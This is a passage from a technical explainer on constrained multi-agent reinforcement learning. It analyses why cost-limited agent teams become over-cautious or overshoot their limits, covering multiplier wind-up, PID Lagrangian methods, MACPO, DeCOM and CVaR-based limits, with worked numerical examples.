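where ζ measures how far inside the limits some policy can stay. If they must learn by acting, and must stay within the limits while they do, it grows as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is no larger than ζ. Halving the tolerance then takes 32 times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes about a thousand times as many. These are upper bounds, so they show that learning is possible in principle more than they predict what it would cost.

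The guarantee is also only for *an* equilibrium, which can be a poor one. In the counterexample, "both pick 1" is an equilibrium that earns 3, just below the best 3.09. The lifting agents can do far worse. Suppose both start with the same probability of lifting, and the first agent moves first:

| Both start at | First agent moves to | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
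| 0.10 | 0.444 | 0.044 |
| 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.086 |

The first agent to move uses all the remaining budget, and then neither can move again. The team uses its whole budget in every row except the top one, so the lost reward comes from how the agents divide the increase between them. When both start at 0.1, the primal algorithm earns about twice as much reward as turn-taking because both agents move up together.

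In this example, the worst choice is to start with all agents always resting, because they are already in equilibrium and the process stops before anyone lifts. Such a cautious start is still natural for a method that has to begin within the limits.

### A shared coin or a clock

The most direct remedy is to give the agents common randomness, which does not require them to communicate while they act. The designer can load the same list of random numbers into every agent before deployment, or one agent can choose the plan at random and send it to the others at the start.

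Khan and Subramanian (2025) show that a team gains nothing by having each agent privately draw a whole policy at the start instead of randomising each action separately. They also show that if the agents draw a plan jointly, they need no private randomness, because every plan on the list can be deterministic. The lifting agents need just two plans, "both lift" and "both rest". For teams with a finite number of possible observations, Khan and Subramanian prove that these joint draws can achieve exactly what a coordinator could. This coordinator has only the information that all the agents share, and tells each agent how to respond to whatever it sees privately.

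The primal-dual method already produces suitable policies. When training alternates between lifting and resting, the designer can save both policies and have the whole team draw one of them before each episode. Choosing each with probability 0.5 earns the full 0.5 within the average budget, which the last policy alone cannot do. All the agents must use the *same* draw. If each picks a saved policy for itself, one of them lifts alone half the time, and the team earns 0.25 at a cost of 0.75.

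A shared clock can replace the coin. Suppose the agents attempt ten lifts in an episode and the total cost may be at most 5. They can lift together on the first five attempts and rest on the others. This earns 5, as much as the coin does on average, and it meets the limit in every episode. A signal that all the agents can see, such as a traffic light, would also work. In long tasks where agents know the time or see the same events, I expect the duality gap to be small, so it probably isn't the main reason that such teams are too cautious.

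### Agreeing on a joint action

Common randomness doesn't help agents that can't find the right joint action. The lifting agents that learned by gradients stayed at rest until λ fell to about 0.01, although lifting together became worthwhile at λ = 1. They needed a way to consider changing both their actions at once.

A coordination graph is one way to coordinate agents' choices. Each agent is a point on the graph, and a line joins two agents if the value of one's action depends on what the other does. The method assumes that the team's value is a sum of terms, one for each line. Neighbours exchange messages to find the best joint action. A message from agent 2 to agent 1 lists, for each action agent 1 might take, the best value agent 2 could achieve in response.

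For the lifting agents, the message about lifting has the value 1 − λ, because agent 2 would do best to lift as well. The message about resting has the value 0. Agent 1 therefore lifts whenever λ is below 1, and agent 2 does the same. The agents now switch at λ = 1 instead of at 0.01 and 99, so a team at rest starts lifting again as soon as λ falls below 1.

In a longer chain, each agent adds the messages it has received before it sends its own. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, but a chain of them has only nine lines, each with four pairs of actions. The answer is exact if the graph has no loops and usually approximate if it has them.

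*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (CG-CMARL) applies message passing over such a graph to agents with cost limits. Its agents have separate multipliers, so the method addresses how agents choose joint actions more than how they divide one shared budget. A fully shared cost may be harder to represent on a graph. The chance that two neighbouring robots collide fits naturally as a term for the line between them, but the amount by which a district exceeds its electricity cap isn't a sum of terms for pairs of buildings.

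Message passing also can't replace the coin. At λ = 1 the two messages are tied, and if the agents break the tie separately, one may lift while the other rests. If they always break it the same way, they again have a policy with either a cost of 1 or a reward of 0.

### Warnings about hazards

In Co2PO, Patel and Truong's method, agents communicate more selectively. They send messages when they predict a high hazard, so that teammates can adjust at that moment. The idea is that agents that expect a warning can act freely the rest of the time instead of being careful everywhere.

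This addresses a lack of information. If a robot can't see that its teammate is about to enter a narrow passage, a warning lets it wait on that occasion and go on the others. The lifting agents see the same thing at every attempt, so a warning that depends only on the situation would add nothing. They would need a message with a random element, such as "I am going to lift this time".

Patel and Truong argue that global penalties make teams too cautious. Their HalfCheetah results fit part of that claim. MAPPO-Lagrangian used almost none of its cost budget, while Co2PO used more of it and got 7% more reward.

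But this doesn't show that the global penalty was the cause. Co2PO also has a multiplier on the team's cost, so both methods have a global penalty. MAPPO-Lagrangian also had a lower learning rate and a much higher initial multiplier. Its team could have learned to avoid cost early in training because of the high multiplier, much as the lifting agents learn to rest when their multiplier is high. The ant task doesn't support the claim, because even the teams that ignored cost incurred none there.

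A better test would train Co2PO with its messages switched off and everything else unchanged, and would also train MAPPO-Lagrangian with Co2PO's initial multiplier and learning rate. If the agents left the budget unused only when the messages were off, the lack of coordination would be the likely cause. Shmueli and Shperberg ran a test close to the first one when they trained CA-MAMBA without messages, and that team became less careful and worse at its task.

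## Training dynamics that overshoot the limit

Training may not lead agents to the best policy within the limit, even when they could carry it out. Each update responds to the cost the team incurred under slightly older policies, so a correction can be too large or last too long.

### When every agent corrects the same excess

Suppose four agents share a total cost of 12 and a budget of 10. Each agent sees the excess of 2 and changes its policy enough to remove all of it. Together they remove 8, so the cost falls to 4 and the team leaves 6 of its budget unused.

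The same mistake happens in reverse. If each agent now uses the whole slack of 6, the cost rises by 24, to 28. The next correction lowers the cost to zero, and the one after that raises it to 40. The cost then keeps alternating between 0 and 40, averaging twice the budget, so simultaneous correction alone does not make the agents too cautious.

If each of N agents corrects a fraction k of the excess, then

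new excess = (1 − Nk) × old excess

With N agents and step size k, the swings die out only if Nk is below 2, so a step size that works for a small team can fail for a larger one. When k = 0.4, four agents multiply the excess by −0.6 each time, so it shrinks, but six agents multiply it by −1.4, so it grows.

The problem here is how far the team moves in one update. The earlier result that penalizing every agent for the full cost isn't double counting still holds, because it concerns which policy is best at a given λ.

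### Why the swings can end in caution

The error settles on the cautious side only if training responds differently to excess and slack. Suppose the four agents still remove any excess at once, but each adds back only 1% of the slack per update. After the cost falls to 4, the slack shrinks by 4% per update, and the team needs 44 updates to get back to a cost of 9. If a noisy batch then gives a measured cost of 11, each agent removes 1, the true cost falls to 5, and the team needs another 40 updates to return to 9. The team therefore spends nearly all of its training below the limit.

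This difference in speed is plausible because agents can quickly stop acting but may need many attempts to relearn how to act well. A team that has stopped exploring may never start again, as the lifting agents showed.

The designer's choice of when to stop also matters, because saving the latest policy that met the limit always selects one from a low point in the swings. In the example where the cost alternates between 0 and 40, that policy has a cost of zero.

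### Multiplier wind-up

Patel and Truong blame over-caution partly on timing, because Lagrangian methods react to violations only after they occur. The multiplier can also stay high long after the violations have stopped, which control engineers call wind-up.

Suppose the team exceeds its budget by 5 for 20 updates, with a step size of 0.05. Each update adds 0.25 to λ, so λ rises from 0 to 5. If the agents then cut their cost to 1 below the budget, each update lowers λ by only 0.05, and λ takes 100 updates to return to zero. If the agents would use the whole budget at λ = 1.2, the penalty on cost is too high for the first 76 of those updates.

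The step size does not affect this recovery time. As long as λ stays above zero, its change is the step size times the running total of J_C − d. The team has built up a total excess of 100, so it needs a total slack of 100 to return λ to its starting value. A tenfold step size leaves the recovery time at 100 updates but raises λ's peak to 50, unless the agents respond sooner. With λ that high, they might stop acting altogether. This fits Shmueli and Shperberg's test on HalfCheetah, where a tenfold step size for the multiplier drove CA-MAMBA's cost to zero and more than halved its reward.

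Costs are never negative, so slack can't exceed the budget, and with a budget of zero λ could never fall. Excess can be many times larger than the budget. In Patel and Truong's HalfCheetah runs, the unconstrained team had a cost of 667 against a budget of 25. A constrained team that reached that cost would need about 26 updates at zero cost to undo the increase in λ from a single update.

Keeping λ from going below zero adds another asymmetry. If a team starts training under budget, λ stays at zero, so the unused budget does not offset later excesses, each of which raises λ.

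Wind-up alone causes only temporary caution. If training continues and the agents keep exploring, λ eventually falls and the cost rises again. The caution lasts only if training ends first, the policies' learning rate has become too small, or the agents have stopped trying the actions they would need to become less cautious.

### Other agents' exploration

Exploration can make the early excess much larger in a team, especially when the cost depends on what several agents do at once. Suppose ten robots share a junction, and the cost is the number of pairs, out of 45, that enter together. If each robot enters with probability 0.2 while exploring, the expected cost is 45 × 0.2² = 1.8. If that probability later drops to 0.05, the expected cost drops to 0.11, a sixteenth as much, because it scales with the square of the probability.

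With a budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.05, 100 updates at the early cost would raise λ by 6.5, and reversing that increase would take about 335 updates at the later cost. Two robots exploring in the same way would have a cost of only 0.04 and would never exceed the budget.

Exploration also makes entering the junction look more dangerous to each robot. A robot that enters meets 1.8 others on average during exploration, compared with 0.45 later. It therefore learns to avoid the junction partly because of exploratory behaviour that its teammates will soon stop.

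Early violations harm nobody when training takes place in a simulator, so the designer could keep λ low until exploration has fallen. However, the agents might learn behavior that is hard to change later.

### Proportional and derivative terms

The usual multiplier rule is what control engineers call integral control, because the price depends on the accumulated excess. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) brought in the other two terms of a standard PID controller, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. In its general form, the rule is

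λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I E + K_D Δe)

where e is the current excess J_C − d, E is its running total, and Δe is its change since the last update. The three K values are fixed weights. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary rule, with K_I as the step size.

Suppose the team is 5 over budget and the agents will cut their cost once λ reaches 2.5. With integral control alone and K_I = 0.05, λ takes 10 updates to get there. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.4 contributes 2 immediately, so λ reaches 2.5 after two updates, and the integral term is only 0.5 instead of 2.5. If the cost then drops to 1 below the budget, λ falls to 0.05 at the next update, compared with 2.45 under integral control alone.

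A sudden drop in the multiplier λ can set off a new swing, which the derivative term can dampen. If the cost has risen by 2 since the last update, a K_D of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the sum that sets λ, even if the cost is still below the budget. When the cost falls quickly, the same term lowers λ early.

The drawback of the proportional and derivative terms is that they make λ more sensitive to noise in the measured cost. If the measured cost varies by 3 between batches, integral control with K_I = 0.05 moves λ by 0.15, but the proportional term moves it by 1.2. The derivative term can be even more sensitive because it compares two noisy measurements. The cost may be particularly noisy in a team with many exploring agents, and the comparisons of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian don't test whether these terms help in that case.

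### Cost critics that expect the worst

A cost critic can also be biased. Designers sometimes bias it upwards on purpose, because a critic that underestimates danger leads agents into it.

Suppose a delivery robot can stop, drive carefully or rush:

| | Stop | Drive carefully | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| True expected cost | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Reward minus cost, λ = 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
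| Pessimistic cost estimate | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Reward minus estimate, λ = 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The accurate critic rates careful driving highest, while the pessimistic critic rates stopping highest and rates careful driving and rushing almost the same. If the robot couldn't stop, the pessimistic critic would give it little reason to drive carefully.

Adding 5 to all three estimates wouldn't change the robot's choice, because a policy learns from differences between actions, but it could still affect the multiplier. In the pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian, Gu and colleagues estimate the excess from the cost critic's predictions, not directly from measured costs. A critic that overestimates every cost by 5 would then effectively lower a budget of 20 to 15.

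In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to limit pessimism to the cases that need it. Their Uncertain Safety Critic estimates how uncertain its prediction is for each recorded state and action by measuring how strongly that sample could change the critic's parameters. The pessimistic part of the critic's training gets a weight of log(1 + u), where u is the uncertainty, and this weight doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An unfamiliar, high-cost case with u = 3 therefore gets a weight of 2.77, about 29 times the 0.095 given to a familiar, low-cost case with u = 0.1.

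The method then picks the most uncertain samples and moves their estimates towards those of similar samples that the critic predicts confidently. A penalty keeps the new critic close to the old one.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, each with a single agent. The table gives average reward and average cost, and the limits are the values of χ that the paper prints beside each task, presumably the cost limits:

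| Task | Limit | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
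| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The evidence for the flattened signal is better than the evidence for excessive caution. On CarGoal2, the slope error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic led to higher cost than the standard critic on four of the six tasks, and to higher reward on four. It lost reward while leaving budget unused only on FetchReach, and even there its cost was higher than the standard critic's. The new critic exceeded the presumed limit on four tasks, so some of its reward came from exceeding the budget.

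Nobody appears to have tested the method with a team of agents. It may not transfer, because a teammate's new policy can make old samples misleading, and a critic may assign high confidence to its estimates for behaviour that no longer occurs.

Zheng and colleagues use a different safeguard in SafeDiSTL. Each agent has a cost critic that receives only that agent's observation and the worst violation so far, while a central critic receives the whole state. A consistency penalty pulls the average of the agents' predictions towards the central prediction. This makes the local critics less likely to become pessimistic together, but it can't correct a biased central critic. Because the penalty applies to the average, one agent's estimate can also be too high if another's is too low.

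### How MACPO keeps updates small

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) tries to prevent violations by restricting each policy change, instead of relying on a multiplier to adjust. Gu and colleagues built it from constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method. It relies mainly on a trust region, which limits how far a policy may move in one update. It measures that distance with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

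One iteration works as follows:

1. The agents collect a batch of experience with their current policies.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent finds the change that should raise reward most, subject to its cost limit and the trust region.
4. A line search shortens that change until the batch predicts both a higher reward and an acceptable cost.
5. If no such change exists, the agent takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and only lowers its cost.
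6. The algorithm reweights the reward estimates to account for the new policy, and the next agent repeats the process.

The guarantee rests on a bound. When all the agents change their policies, agent i's new cost is at most

old cost + predicted change from its own policy + K × (sum of all agents' KL distances)

where K = 4γA/(1 − γ)² and A is the largest size of the agent's cost advantage. The last term covers the effect that the agents have on each other by changing which states they visit. If the team starts within its limits and the updates respect the bound exactly, reward never falls and no limit is ever broken.

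Exact compliance would make learning extremely slow. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, K is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 5 below its limit and its own policy change has no predicted effect on that cost, the total KL distance can be only 0.00013. A single agent using the whole allowance could raise a 50% probability to about 50.8%. If ten agents divided it equally, each could reach only about 50.25%.

The steps also shrink as the team approaches a limit. Each agent's trust region depends on the remaining slack of the others, so if one agent is exactly at its limit, the agents that update before it can't change their policies. Those that update after it can do so only if it has lowered its own predicted cost enough. The theorem doesn't rule out excessive caution, because a team whose policies stop changing still satisfies the guarantee that reward doesn't fall and no limit is broken.

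The practical algorithm uses an average KL distance, a larger trust region and simplified formulas for reward and cost. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations can produce policies that exceed a cost limit, which is why the recovery step exists.

That step could also cause overshoot, because its length is based on the size of the trust region, not on how far the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost is only 0.1 over the limit and a full step lowers it by 3, the agent ends up 2.9 below its limit unless the line search shortens the step.

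### A shared cost in MACPO

The guarantee assumes that each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. When the cost is shared, a teammate's action can also change it immediately, so the prediction for one agent's policy can miss part of the immediate effect.

A designer could still give every agent a copy of the team's cost and limit, but this would recreate the four-agent example. MACPO updates the reward estimates after each agent updates its policy, but its cost estimates come from the original policies. The second agent therefore doesn't account for the excess of 2 that the first has already removed, and tries to remove it again. When there is slack, each agent may try to use all of it.

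Updating the cost estimate after each agent's turn would avoid this. The first agent would remove the excess of 2, leaving none for the others to remove. But the random order would determine which agent holds back, even if another could do so with less loss of reward.

A joint update would avoid both problems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes treating the team as one large agent with a global cost as the most direct extension of single-agent methods. During central training, the algorithm could choose all the policy changes together and require their combined effect to remove an excess of 2. It could assign more of the reduction to the agents that would lose the least reward. Each agent could still act separately after training. However, the calculation grows with the size of the team.

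Gu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't fully match their theory. In the Ant tasks, several agents control the joints of one robot in a corridor. Each step incurs a cost of 1 if the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or falls over. This cost depends on how the whole robot moves, and therefore on every agent's actions.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and the first results

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces MACPO's constrained calculation with multipliers and PPO's clipping rule. It keeps the random order and the reweighted rewards but avoids the compute-heavy matrix calculations. In the original experiments, each agent took five gradient steps per batch, adjusting its multipliers as it went.

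Read literally, the published pseudocode resets every multiplier to zero at the start of each agent's update, so λ couldn't build up across iterations. Later implementations seem to differ. Patel and Truong, for example, report an initial multiplier of 0.78, which would matter little if it were reset each time. Two experiments labelled MAPPO-Lagrangian may therefore have quite different training dynamics.

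Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three unconstrained algorithms, using five training runs for each. Both methods quickly brought costs to zero or nearly zero, while the unconstrained teams kept exceeding the cost limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO and beat unconstrained MAPPO on the harder Ant tasks. Both earned less reward on every task than HAPPO, an unconstrained method with the same sequential updates.

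These results showed in 2021 that constrained teams could learn difficult movements. Gu and colleagues treated near-zero cost as a success, which it was for safety, but it can also mean that the agents used less of the allowed cost than they could have.

### First-order updates

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, argue that MACPO's approximations often make its updates infeasible, and that the resulting recovery steps waste samples. Their alternative, MAFOCOPS, first works out the best new action probabilities without worrying about whether a neural network can represent them. In each state, the new probability of an action is proportional to

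old probability × exp((reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the policy favours the better actions. Suppose an agent picks between two actions equally often. The bold action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, and the cautious one has −1 for both. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probability of the bold action rises to 73%. With λ = 2, it falls to 12%.

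The method then trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as possible. It ignores samples from states where the policy has already moved too far, and stops early if the average change is too large.

MAFOCOPS uses the ordinary multiplier rule but caps λ, which limits wind-up directly. In the earlier example, a cap of 2 would cut the recovery from 100 updates to 40. If the cap is too low to enforce the limit, the team will keep exceeding it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the cap, reward fell by 6.7% on average. They take this as a sign that the method isn't very sensitive to the setting, but it also suggests that a cap helps a little.

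Zhao and colleagues tested three constrained methods on divided robots. All three met their limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. On HalfCheetah the final results were similar, but MAFOCOPS learned faster. MAPPO-Lagrangian depended heavily on its multiplier settings, so they tuned it separately for each type of task.

The clearest sign of overshoot came from a task in which agents controlled a robotic hand to turn an object. MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to meet the limit, and then its cost dropped suddenly and its reward worsened. This pattern is consistent with wind-up, although the results don't show how the multiplier changed during training. MAFOCOPS had a similar drop in cost, but its reward still rose.

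Like MACPO, MAFOCOPS formally gives each agent its own costs, so its theory doesn't solve the problem of simultaneous correction under a shared limit.

### Separate policies for reward and cost

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *DeCOM*, work with limits on the team's average cost, which is a shared constraint. They split each agent's policy in two. A base policy proposes an action and sends it to neighbouring agents. A perturbation policy then adjusts the proposal after seeing the neighbours' proposals:

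final action = base action + κ × perturbation

where κ sets the size of the adjustment. Training changes the base policies to raise reward and the perturbation policies to reduce violations. For each limit D, the violation loss is

(max(0, J_C − D))²

If the team exceeds the cost limit by 2, the squared loss is 4 and its slope is 4. If the excess is 0.5, the slope is 1. Once the team meets the limit, the loss and its slope are both zero, so the pressure to cut cost stops immediately. A Lagrange multiplier that has grown during a violation keeps penalising cost after the violation ends.

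The shared proposals can also help agents avoid making the same correction, since each sees what its neighbours intend to do. But agents don't see each other's adjustments, so two cars that both propose to enter a junction might both brake, unless training has taught them to respond differently.

In one test, three hunters collected treasure and brought it to a bank while avoiding three unsafe regions, each with its own limit:

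| Method | Reward | Region 1 (limit 0.6) | Region 2 (limit 0.8) | Region 3 (limit 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.67 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | −1.42 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| Lagrangian | −1.52 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 2.38 |
| DeCOM, no shared proposals | −1.20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| DeCOM | −1.24 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

DeCOM's teams used only 56% to 72% of each limit. The violation loss doesn't reward staying that far below the limit, so the unused budget may come from inaccurate cost critics or from adjustments that were too large. Some of the lost reward may be due to difficulty learning the task rather than caution, since even a small fixed penalty eliminated the reward while barely changing the costs.

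The Lagrangian team did worse than the unpenalised team on reward and on all three costs. Yang and colleagues report that its training fluctuated heavily and never converged. Unstable training can evidently lower reward without making a team safer.

A related test set a limit of zero on unfairness, measured as differences in how far the agents travelled, and no method came close to meeting it. The Lagrangian team earned a reward of −1.41 with an unfairness of 8.99, while the team with no penalty earned 4.46 with an unfairness of 8.91. Because the limit was zero, the Lagrangian multiplier could only rise, so the result is at least consistent with severe wind-up.

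In a simulation of 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, DeCOM earned the most revenue, at 19,287, compared with 18,945 for the unconstrained team and 18,819 for the Lagrangian one. Its gap between supply and demand was 89.1, just within the limit of 90, but its unfairness was 63.0, above the limit of 60. Sharing proposals probably helped keep drivers from all heading to the same area, so the extra revenue doesn't measure how much caution DeCOM removed.

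### Updates without a central trainer

Agents learning across a network may have no central algorithm to calculate λ. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) lets each agent keep its own estimate of the multipliers for the shared constraints. The agents bring these estimates into agreement, much as the buildings sharing a grid limit did by averaging with their neighbours.

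In *Networked Multiagent Safe Reinforcement Learning for Low-carbon Demand Management in Distribution Network* (2023), each agent estimates an action's advantage for the whole network and exchanges what it has learned with its neighbours. It then makes a constrained update within a trust region, much as in MACPO.

Agents can overshoot even when they agree on how far the team is over budget. If four agents correctly agree that the excess is 2, each may still try to remove all of it. Information also takes time to travel along a network. In a line of ten agents that talk only to their neighbours, information from one end needs nine exchanges to reach the other, so the last agent may still be cutting its cost after the violation has ended.

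Another objection comes from Gu and colleagues, who argue that the agreement required by an earlier consensus method effectively makes neighbouring agents share policy parameters, which can rule out the best policies. This shouldn't apply when agents agree only on λ, since they can respond differently to the same value.

### What the 2026 comparisons add

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian look less reliable in newer experiments than in the original ones. In Shmueli and Shperberg's robot tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian left almost its whole budget unused even after the longest training, while MACPO used much more. However, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned less reward than MACPO only on HalfCheetah.

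Temporary wind-up doesn't easily explain that result, because MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was near zero after a tenth of the training and still near zero at the end. A falling multiplier should have let the cost rise again, unless the step size was so small that λ hardly moved. The agents may instead have settled into a slow gait and stopped exploring alternatives.

The same two baselines broke the safety rule in most of Zheng and colleagues' transport episodes but gave up more than half of the achievable trips in traffic. Since they erred in both directions, the algorithms probably don't have a built-in bias towards caution. Their starting multipliers, step sizes and measures of cost may matter more. None of these comparisons varied the multiplier's settings while tracking both the multiplier and the team's cost during training. Doing so would show whether reward dropped after the multiplier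 had grown too large.

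## Limits on the average, on bad outcomes and on every step

How a designer measures cost can matter as much as how the agents train. The form of the limit also matters, because a team that must never cause a violation has to give up more reward than a team that may cause a few, even when both are trained well.

### Four limits on the same costs

Let C be the team's total cost in one episode. Most of the limits so far cap its average:

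E[C] ≤ d

A chance limit caps how often the cost may exceed a threshold:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes if δ = 0.05. A tail limit caps that average:

CVaR_δ(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_δ(C) = min over α of [ α + E[max(0, C − α)] / δ ]

The α that gives the minimum is the value-at-risk, the cost at which the worst 5% begins.

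An every-step limit allows no violation at all:

h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

Here h measures how far the state s_t is past the boundary of safety. It is negative when the team has room to spare.

Suppose an episode's cost is the sum of its violations, and a team can choose among four policies. The four limits are an average cost of at most 10, at most a 5% chance of a cost above 10, an average cost of at most 10 over the worst 5% of episodes, and no violations at any step.

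| Policy | Episodes costing 0, 5, 20 and 60 | Average | Over 10 | Worst 5% | Any violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 20%, 6%, 4% | 4.6 | 10% | 52 | 30% | 100 |
| B | 70%, 26%, 0%, 4% | 3.7 | 4% | 49 | 30% | 92 |
| C | 70%, 30%, 0%, 0% | 1.5 | 0% | 5 | 30% | 80 |
| D | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 55 |

Policy A passes the average limit easily but fails the other three. B passes only the average and chance limits, C passes everything except the every-step limit, and D passes all four. The best reward within the limit, J*, is therefore 100, 92, 80 or 55, depending on which limit the designer chose. A team that follows D earns 45 less than one that follows A, a loss that is fully justified if the designer allowed no violations but entirely excessive if the designer asked only for an average of 10.

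With the same d and δ, a team that meets the tail limit also meets the average and chance limits. But meeting the chance limit doesn't guarantee a low average. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in 4% of episodes and zero in the rest meets the 5% chance limit, but its average cost is 40.

Designers sometimes try to avoid bad outcomes by lowering the average budget, which can make agents too cautious. A budget of 2 would rule out A and B, as intended, but it would also rule out a policy that costs exactly 5 in every episode, which the tail limit allows.

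### When costs strike together

With several agents, the worst outcomes depend on whether the agents' costs coincide. Suppose each of 100 buildings runs a heavy machine for one hour in every hundred, and each running machine adds 10 to that hour's cost. The buildings can take turns, pick their hours independently or all pick the same hour:

| Timing | Average cost | Hours costing over 20 | Average of the worst 5% |
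|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Independent | 10 | 7.9% | 34 |
| All together | 10 | 1% | 200 |

Each building runs its machine equally often in all three cases, so the average cost is the same, and a limit on the average either allows all three or rules out all three. When the machines run independently, high costs in some buildings are partly offset by low costs in others, as with pooled reserves. The cost in the worst 5% of hours is then only about three times the average, compared with 20 times if all the machines run together.

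A chance limit can favour the wrong team here. If at most 5% of hours may have a cost above 20, the buildings that all run together pass and the independent ones fail, because the limit applies to how often the cost exceeds 20, not by how much. A tail limit of 40 reverses this result.

A tail limit therefore constrains the agents' joint behaviour. The buildings that run their machines at the same time could meet it by spreading out their hours, without using the machines any less. If they can't coordinate their timing, they have to use the machines less, and part of the reward they lose is due to the lack of coordination.

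### Penalties that match the limit

A primal-dual method constrains the quantity its penalty measures. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) studies agents with separate rewards and a shared safety condition, such as a voltage limit where several buildings connect to the grid. The condition is C(x) ≤ 0 in every state x, and the usual penalty is λC(x). Because C can be negative in safe states, ten steps at −1 can offset one step at +10. The method therefore keeps the average of C at or below zero but limits neither how often violations happen nor how bad they are.

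A small change to the penalty lets it limit bad outcomes. For a chance limit, the penalty uses 1 − β in place of C(x) in states where C is at or above a chosen threshold, and −β in all other states, where β is the allowed probability. If β = 0.1, a bad state incurs a penalty of 0.9λ and any other state earns a credit of 0.1λ, so penalties and credits balance when a tenth of the states are bad. For a tail limit, the penalty counts only the part of C above a level α, minus a small allowance.

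These limits apply to time steps, not whole episodes. A 10% limit on the chance of a violation allows violations in a tenth of the steps of every episode, or in every step of a tenth of the episodes. Discounting also gives early steps more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the steps after step 500 together have less than 1% of the total weight.

The choice of α affects how cautious the team becomes. For any α, the expression α + E[max(0, C − α)]/δ is at least as large as the true CVaR, so keeping it under the limit keeps the CVaR under the limit too. But a poor α makes a policy look riskier than it is. For policy C above, α = 5 gives the correct value of 5, while α = 0 gives 1.5/0.05 = 30. With α = 0, the team would therefore have to reject a policy that meets the limit of 10. Tabas and colleagues set α by training once with α = 0 and measuring the value-at-risk of the resulting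 policy.

They also change the critic. The value of every state changes when λ changes, and an ordinary critic has to learn the new values from experience. Suppose a state has an expected future reward of 20 and an expected future cost of 5. Its value is 15 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 2, but an ordinary critic trained at λ = 1 still predicts 15 when λ rises to 2. A structured critic learns the 20 and the 5 separately and combines them using the current λ, so it immediately predicts 10.

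In a simulation by Tabas and colleagues, two agents tried to reach targets that they couldn't both reach safely. The modified penalty and the structured critic each helped the team meet a chance limit sooner. In the test with a tail limit, the ordinary penalty made the team what they call "overly conservative", with low risk but less reward. The modified penalty brought the bound on CVaR to its target.

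However, the two penalties enforced different limits. The ordinary penalty required an average of zero or less, which was stricter in this task than the chosen tail limit. The team trained with the ordinary penalty may have been only as cautious as that average limit required, even though it was too cautious for the tail limit.

### Dividing the tail risk

*Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources* (Gautier, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) limits a team's CVaR, which is its average total resource use in the worst episodes. Each agent's risk contribution is its own average cost in those same episodes, so the contributions add up to the team's CVaR.

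In one example, two agents have independent, normally distributed costs with averages of 0 and 3. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of 2 for each. The team's CVaR at 5% is 8.8, with the first agent contributing 2.9 and the second 5.9. Measured separately, the agents' CVaRs would be 4.1 and 7.1, which add up to about 11.3. This total is higher than the team's CVaR because the agents' worst episodes rarely coincide. Separate tail limits would have to allow for the higher total.

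Their algorithm, RCA, starts with policies that ignore the limit and makes the agents more careful one at a time:

1. Simulate the team and estimate its CVaR and each agent's risk contribution.
2. Stop if the CVaR is below the limit.
3. Choose the agent with the largest risk contribution relative to its expected reward.
4. Give that agent a slightly lower risk target and find its best policy for that target, treating the other agents' costs in the worst episodes as fixed numbers.
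5. Return to step 1.

This avoids planning for all the agents' states together. It also avoids most overshoot, because the team stops as soon as it meets the limit.

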